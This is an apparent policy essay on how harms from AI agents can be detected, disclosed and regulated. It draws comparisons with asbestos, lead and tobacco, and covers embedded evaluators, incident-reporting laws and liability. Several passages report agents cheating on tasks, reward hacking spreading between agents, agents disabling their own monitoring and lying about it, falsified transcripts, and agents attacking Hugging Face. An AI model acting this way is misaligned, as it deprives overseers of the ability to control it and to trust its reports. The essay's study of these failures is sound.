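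Developers can reverse a change that turns out to be faulty, and the share of changes that were reversals fell slightly over the period. Developers also didn't fix bugs unusually often in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they would be hard to explain if the company's agents had been cheating as often as the worst model did in Gray Swan's tests.

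The study is weaker evidence about subtle faults, because developers reverse only the changes they know to be bad, and they were checking less. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a loss of quality, and they studied only one company, which had unusually favourable conditions for using AI.

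Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that by June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on all code in early 2024. For code without traces of AI, the figure was 46 per cent. Cleaner code would need fewer comments, so the decline does not prove that reviewers are missing more errors, but it does make a low count of known errors less reassuring.

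### How software differs from a chemical

Some properties of software should make its harms much easier to find than those of asbestos or PCBs, and others could make them harder to find.

| | Chemicals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Often missing | Logs of the agent's actions |
| Time until harm appears | 10 to 40 years for asbestos | Often minutes or hours, but possibly years for a hidden flaw in code |
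| Correction after sale | Difficult once a substance is in buildings or food chains | Possible remotely if the developer runs the model |
| Change in the product | Little over decades | New versions within months or weeks |
| Signs of harm | Illness, though its cause may be unclear | Sometimes none that the user can see |
| Unexposed people | Almost none for leaded petrol | Already few in some workplaces |
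| Spread of harm | One person's asbestosis does not give it to another | Agents can copy cheating from each other |

The biggest advantage in noticing harms from AI agents is that their runs are logged. OpenAI could find one breach among billions of runs nearly two months later, while nobody can now measure the dust that an insulation worker breathed in 1950. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogued incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

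That finding offers limited comfort, because an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but the logs were still good enough to reconstruct most of what happened. Logs help only if the people who hold them examine them, and OpenAI's managers missed the significance of what a team had seen in May.

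A developer can also withdraw or alter a faulty model within hours if the model runs on the developer's own computers. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep a copy. Changing a model also does not repair the work it has already done. The software harm closest to asbestos in its latency is a security flaw that an agent writes into a customer's program. The flaw can remain there until an attacker finds it, perhaps years after the customer has stopped using that agent.

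Long studies of AI agents are almost useless because new versions come out so often. One of the trials that exposed rofecoxib's effect on the heart ran for three years, and the drug did not change in that time. During the last eight months of He and colleagues' study, Anthropic released three new models that developers could use for coding. Versions can also differ a lot. In reports dated six days apart, Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon.

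A version change can sometimes help investigators, because a jump in errors just after a switch would point to the new model as the cause. But investigators would need to know who was using which version, and the records that He and colleagues obtained did not include this.

The same study shows how quickly a comparison group can disappear. After the last of the three releases, only 36 of the developers were still working without AI. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had brought users any extra benefit, and a modest extra harm would have been as hard to detect. As with lead, investigators can still compare heavy users with light ones. But heavy users may differ in other ways, and at this company the developers who adopted AI early were already much more productive.

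Agents can also learn bad habits from each other, which has no parallel among chemicals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

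Cheating that spreads in this way would produce clusters of faults, which a supervisor may notice sooner than the same number scattered at random. Because the cheating spreads, a safety test of one agent alone could also greatly underestimate how often the same model would cheat in a team.

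## Who produces and checks the evidence on AI agents

The companies that develop AI agents hold most of the evidence on how often agents cheat or make mistakes in real work. When an agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer can log every step it takes. A business customer sees only its own tasks but is better placed to judge the results. A log might show that an agent paid an invoice, while only the customer knows that the same invoice had already been paid a week earlier. Researchers have no combined record of agents' actions and their results like the one at Kaiser Permanente, which let researchers match prescriptions for rofecoxib with heart attacks.

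Outsiders can at least test public models, since anyone can pay to use one and give it a task. But these tests cannot measure how often an agent encounters a tempting shortcut in ordinary work. Outsiders also need a developer's permission to test the models it uses only internally.

Developers publish little about what their models do after release. Bommasani and colleagues report that, in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of models in use. The average overall score fell from 58 to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, although the criteria had changed.

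### OpenAI's published cases

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

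Outsiders could hardly have discovered the failure inside OpenAI's own monitoring, but because OpenAI disclosed it, other developers can now look for the same problem in theirs. Companies have often disclosed much less. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

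However, nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from OpenAI's cases, because the number published depends on three things:

Published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

Nineteen published cases would mean 38 actual ones if OpenAI detected every case and published half, or 1,900 if it detected a tenth and published a tenth of those. A rising count of published cases could therefore mean that agents were behaving worse, that OpenAI was searching harder or that it was publishing a larger share of what it found. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose its agents' messages on a German wiki, so it probably doesn't publish every case it detects.

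Under voluntary disclosure, a company that searches thoroughly for problems and publishes everything it finds can also look worse than a rival that does neither. OpenAI could stop publishing its reports if they became too damaging.

### The terms of outside evaluation

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. They received company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

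The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access has already produced criticism that outsiders could not have made. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

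A later dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the increase was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

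A developer's right to redact can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

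That reason is credible because details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. But readers have to take the estimate largely on trust. Redaction mattered much less earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how often agents make mistakes for customers should also be easier to publish than research methods, since a rival cannot learn how to build a better model from an error rate.

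### Whether the evaluators are independent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

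METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that it can be critical. These disagreements do not show that it has authority over Anthropic, because METR has not yet published anything that would force the company to withdraw a profitable model. OpenAI also lists METR as an assessor. If two leading developers rely on the same small organisation, a mistake in its methods could affect the evidence on both.

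METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of research speed, although it received free use of the company's models. Anthropic will directly fund evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm that is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist.

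Even with better funding, evaluators would still have to decide what to measure. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and its independence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Comparison with lead and tobacco research

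The table compares these terms with the arrangements that makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes used.

| Arrangement | Researchers' access | Company's power over the results |
|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Mines study of leaded petrol, 1924 | Its own animal experiments, paid for by General Motors | The Ethyl Corporation had to approve publication |
| Robert Kehoe's laboratory, from the 1920s | Company workers and plants | Kehoe was Ethyl's own medical director |
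| Tobacco industry grants, from 1954 | Mostly general research on disease | The industry's committee chose which projects to fund |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but a right to redact |
| OpenAI's four assessors, 2026 | Within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

METR can tell readers that Anthropic has removed material and whether the omission mattered to the findings. Readers of the 1924 Bureau of Mines report had no such warning. METR also studies the product itself, unlike many scientists who received tobacco industry grants. Anyone who distrusts METR can test a public model independently, and a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can do so with far more resources than Kehoe's critics had.

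The company still chooses its evaluators, decides what is confidential and holds the most useful records. A bad result could reduce its sales, as it could have for Ethyl or DuPont. The C8 Science Panel on PFOA had stronger terms than any of the 2026 evaluators because DuPont had agreed in advance to accept its findings.

### Industry's share of AI research

AI companies also produce much of the research that evaluators and regulators rely on. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies developed nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Universities still led in highly cited papers. Outside researchers can contribute to the science, but they mostly study products that companies have built and can change.

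Company researchers and academics may also choose different questions. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to follow instructions, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues recommended giving outsiders more access to data on deployed systems. Testing before release may prevent harm, but concentrating on it leaves fewer people looking for small errors spread over millions of tasks.

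Researchers compared AI research with tobacco research before AI agents appeared. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. They compared a leading AI conference with an imagined 2019 health conference at which tobacco companies funded the event and many of its speakers. Their count of ties included past jobs and awards, and it did not measure whether those ties changed anyone's findings. Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking is stronger evidence of industry influence because it compared the conclusions of researchers with and without tobacco industry ties.

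### The dispute over evidence before regulation

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policies involving major government commitments should address risks backed by strong evidence. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. They also proposed lists of possible risks and remedies, and a plan for which remedy to use in which circumstances.

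Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent governments from obtaining the evidence they need to meet it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, they argue, but is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 aims for producing more evidence:

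| Purpose | Aims |
|---|---|
| A public body to study AI | A national or international AI governance institute |
| Records from developers | Model registration; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of those records | Redacted versions for the public and full versions for authorities; courts able to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
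| Other evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports |

By one count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 measures and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, creating a government institute.

The old American law on chemicals strongly supports Casper and colleagues' argument, because it required the EPA to have evidence before it could order tests. Companies also have a legal reason not to look for harm. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help an opposing lawyer win a case. Requiring every developer to keep records of risks would remove the advantage of keeping none.

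To estimate what better evidence could be worth, suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that a type of agent causes $10 billion of hidden losses, all of which a restriction would prevent. If the agents are harmless, the restriction would cost $2 billion.

Expected cost of waiting = 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion

Expected cost of restricting = 0.9 × $2 billion = $1.8 billion

Without more evidence, the officials should wait. If a reporting rule revealed before the losses occurred whether the agents were harmful, the officials could restrict them only if they were, which would save the $1 billion. A rule that exposed the harm only half the time would still be worth $500 million if it raised no false alarms. The benefit would be much smaller if developers could satisfy the rule with vague paperwork.

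Supporters of a high standard can answer that process rules also have drawbacks. Published security details could help attackers, and paperwork burdens small companies most. In the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues also warn that people may mistake a pre-release test for an assurance of safety. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models above a certain cost or computing power "practically negligible", but concede that both are poor measures of danger. Such a threshold might miss a cheap agent that cheats often. The worst rate in Gray Swan's tests came from a model in Google's cheaper Flash series.

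Bommasani's position is stronger for restrictions that are hard to undo, such as California's furniture rule. An early ban on some use of agents could deprive businesses of a useful product and push them towards an untested alternative.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had not disclosed ties to companies. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Disclosure matters because readers may weigh a call for more evidence differently if it comes from the industry concerned. But undisclosed ties do not make the article's argument wrong, just as Ronald Fisher's consulting work did not make his argument wrong.

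The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's 2024 article also called for incident reporting and outside testing, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it forbids something.

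### How the California report used history

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state bill on AI safety, SB 1047. He had said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict great damage.

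One argument drawn from tobacco is that publishing information is necessary but not enough, because companies can distort it unless someone independent checks their claims. Something similar happened with climate forecasts in the energy industry. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and predicted that its concentration would rise 25 per cent by 2000. Researchers at Exxon later modelled warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy. Yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its private task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

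The early internet shows how a design can become hard to change. Its engineers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it disabled or slowed 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained as businesses and the public came online. This is the closest of the three cases to AI agents, which businesses are now connecting to their accounts and to each other. Tighter security might have slowed a network that was useful because it was open, which is easy to overlook in hindsight.

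Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of oil and tobacco firms. Many have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though it is not yet clear whether they will keep to them. The distinction is fair, but Kehoe may also have been sincere, and sincerity would not remove the need for outside checks.

The report also gives three examples of regulation that worked without ruining an industry. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and from 1968 the United States required belts in all new cars, over the industry's opposition. Belts have since saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year. Building codes set exact requirements, such as a maximum step height of 7.5 inches, which a builder can follow and an inspector can measure. Pesticide rules combine repeated safety reviews with fines and allow exemptions in emergencies.

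These examples have limited relevance to diffuse harm. Seat belts mainly protect the person wearing them from a sudden and visible injury, while an agent's mistake may harm someone who never chose to use the agent. Regulators can also measure the height of a stair, but they have no accepted measure of an agent's reliability. Pesticides are a closer match, but there too the EPA appeared to give little weight to harm spread thinly across many people.

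## Laws and lawsuits on AI agents so far

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. Lawmakers wrote these laws with disasters in mind, so a developer could obey all of them without ever reporting the small mistakes its agents make in ordinary work. Officials have so far learned more about agents through older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance than through the new reporting laws.

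### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. Every three months, they must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

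New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

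A large number of small losses would almost never meet this definition. A million missed $5 discounts on office supplies would total $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold. Even 300 million of them, totaling $1.5 billion, would not count, because the damage has to arise from a single incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first major test of SB 53. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The office replied that SB 53 was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but in this case agents attacked another company without permission.

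Arnold and Llerena had already doubted that the break-in was reportable, mainly because it did little damage and it was hard to say how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. They object to making developers establish such a risk before reporting, because officials need the reports to judge it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

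The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators changed the test for a "large" developer from computing power to revenue, to bring it closer to California's. An incident report can be short. IRMI lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Recording internal use would be useful, since the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

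From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting date for the law's other main duties, but other summaries give 2027 as the year the law takes effect.

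The Illinois auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain any failure to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit could show whether a company investigates incidents as it promised, but it would not show how often the company's agents pay the wrong invoice unless the company had chosen to include such errors in its safety plan.

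### The EU AI Act and its two timetables

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This second duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

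An incident is serious under the EU AI Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but warn that future incidents of this kind may not be. OpenAI told European regulators about the break-in.

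European rules come closest to covering thinly spread harm. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 makes breaches of fundamental rights reportable if they are significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The guidance's examples include discriminatory recruitment software. An agent that rejected thousands of applicants because of their ethnic origin could therefore trigger a report, even if no single applicant could detect the pattern. An agent that missed thousands of supplier discounts would not, because missing discounts doesn't breach anyone's fundamental rights.

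| Law | Who must report | Time allowed | Could many small errors trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | No, though an audit might find poor monitoring |
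| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Only if they led to a serious outcome |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly postponed) | Makers of high-risk systems | Set by the type of incident | Yes, for large-scale breaches of rights |

Penalties also differ greatly. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, while a $1 million fine in New York would be 0.01 per cent of its revenue.

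### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national rule, as it did with cigarette warnings in 1965. In November 2025 it was considering a ban on state AI rules as part of the annual defence bill. California's attorney general and a bipartisan group of his colleagues objected in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the ban out. In December President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. The order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

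Two drafts followed in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Their draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

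Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force. Like the cigarette law, the House draft would impose modest national duties in exchange for a limit on the states. The Senate draft would give the federal government a power over AI models that none of the three states has given itself.

### California and the FTC turn to older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in without relying on SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, the claim that had succeeded against Meta in New Mexico. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

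According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, fewer than a quarter of that total if all 19 were included in it, but the two counts may use different definitions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

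Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both points may be true, but neither answers the main allegation that OpenAI ran the tests without adequate controls.

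The FTC is also using an older law. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded documents from the two companies about possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

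The FTC's power to stop unfair practices suits diffuse harm unusually well, because under its policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury. In the 1980s it acted against Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised fees on about 207,000 contracts after promising not to. Orkin had collected about $7 million, or roughly $34 per contract, and in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order. The FTC could treat a dishonest AI agent in the same way, but it would first have to find the small losses. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds for the people affected.

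### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

Restrictions have come faster for chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners than for agents. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families then sued over harm to their children, including the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

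New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued. The law took effect in November. California passed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025. Both require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas IRMI notes that the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

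| | Companion chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Widely reported harm | October 2024, suit over Setzer's death | July 2026, Hugging Face break-in |
| First state limit on how the product behaves | May 2025, New York | None by early December 2026 |
| Time taken | 7 months | More than 4 months so far |

The comparison is less clear than the table suggests. In March 2023, newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in a different chatbot, and New York's delay is 26 months if counted from then. Legislators may also need more time to respond to the break-in. SB 53 became law without any victims, because enough legislators were worried about future disasters. However, it regulates what developers disclose and does not limit what their agents may do.

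Identifiable victims probably helped, because Garcia could testify for a specific bill and nobody could blame a 14-year-old for how a company had designed its product. The bill's remedy was also cheap, and the victims were not enough when legislators proposed a more expensive one. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) quotes a stricter California bill that called unsafe companion chatbots "a reckless social experiment on the most vulnerable users". Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, saying that it might amount to a ban for minors, on the same day he signed SB 243.

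The lawsuits also changed the company's behaviour before any court had awarded damages. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several families' cases. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will continue, but anyone who discovers an injury now may find, as many asbestos victims did, that the company responsible has little money left to compensate them.

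### Who would pay for an agent's mistake

An agent is not a legal person, so an injured party has to sue the business that used it or the company that developed it. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The passenger had an unusually easy case because he had kept a screenshot of the false statement and knew exactly what it had cost him.

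Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A common test, which comes from a 1947 American case about a drifting barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an agent pays invoices and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, at an average loss of $50:

Expected loss per invoice = 0.001 × $50 = $0.05

A company is negligent if it skips a 2-cent check that would have prevented the error, but if the only available check costs 10 cents, the company is not negligent and the victim bears the loss.

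Under strict liability, the company would pay in both cases, however careful it had been. It still would not buy the 10-cent check, because paying for the errors costs only 5 cents per invoice. But it would have a reason to invent a cheaper check, or to keep the agent away from invoices where mistakes would be very expensive. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

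Product liability requires a defect in how a product was designed or made, or in its warnings. Many courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to the negligence test, although lawyers often call product liability strict. An agent's mistake would therefore not prove that its design was defective.

Courts also have not settled whether software is a product. In Garcia's case, a federal judge let claims about the design of the Character.AI app proceed in May 2025. Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including two for product liability and two for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. An individual suit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), combines the same theories and adds "negligent undertaking", which means carelessly performing a protective service one has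 taken on. These cases concern what a chatbot said, but if courts accept that a chatbot is a product, plaintiffs could use the same reasoning in suits over what an agent did.

A person with a small loss would usually recover nothing under any of these theories. Negligence and product liability mostly compensate injury and damaged property. Courts leave purely financial losses to the contract, and software contracts commonly limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid. Even without such a limit, few people would pay a $30 court filing fee to recover a missed $5 discount.

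A class action, in which one suit covers everyone affected, could combine a million $5 losses into one $5 million claim. If the lawyers took 30 per cent, each business would get at most $3.50. But many contracts require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free.

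A new EU directive makes some claims easier by treating software as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so a small business that missed a discount still could not claim under it.

### The dispute over liability and regulation

Some people would rely on existing law because courts can consider a new kind of harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict it. In 2023 four federal agencies, including the FTC, declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. California's suit supports this view, since the state obtained the figure of 80 incidents without any law on AI agents. But Bonta's office began investigating because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Existing law works much less well for errors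 that go unnoticed or are too small to sue over.

Supporters of strict liability think negligence is too hard for victims to prove, because they would have to show what a careful AI developer should have done when the field has few settled standards. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages after minor accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that companies pay for the risk they took. The break-in might qualify for such damages. But strict liability could discourage useful agents as well as careless ones, much as lawsuits drove the safe drug Bendectin off the market. It also does little about losses spread thinly across many people, because a company pays nothing under either rule if nobody sues.

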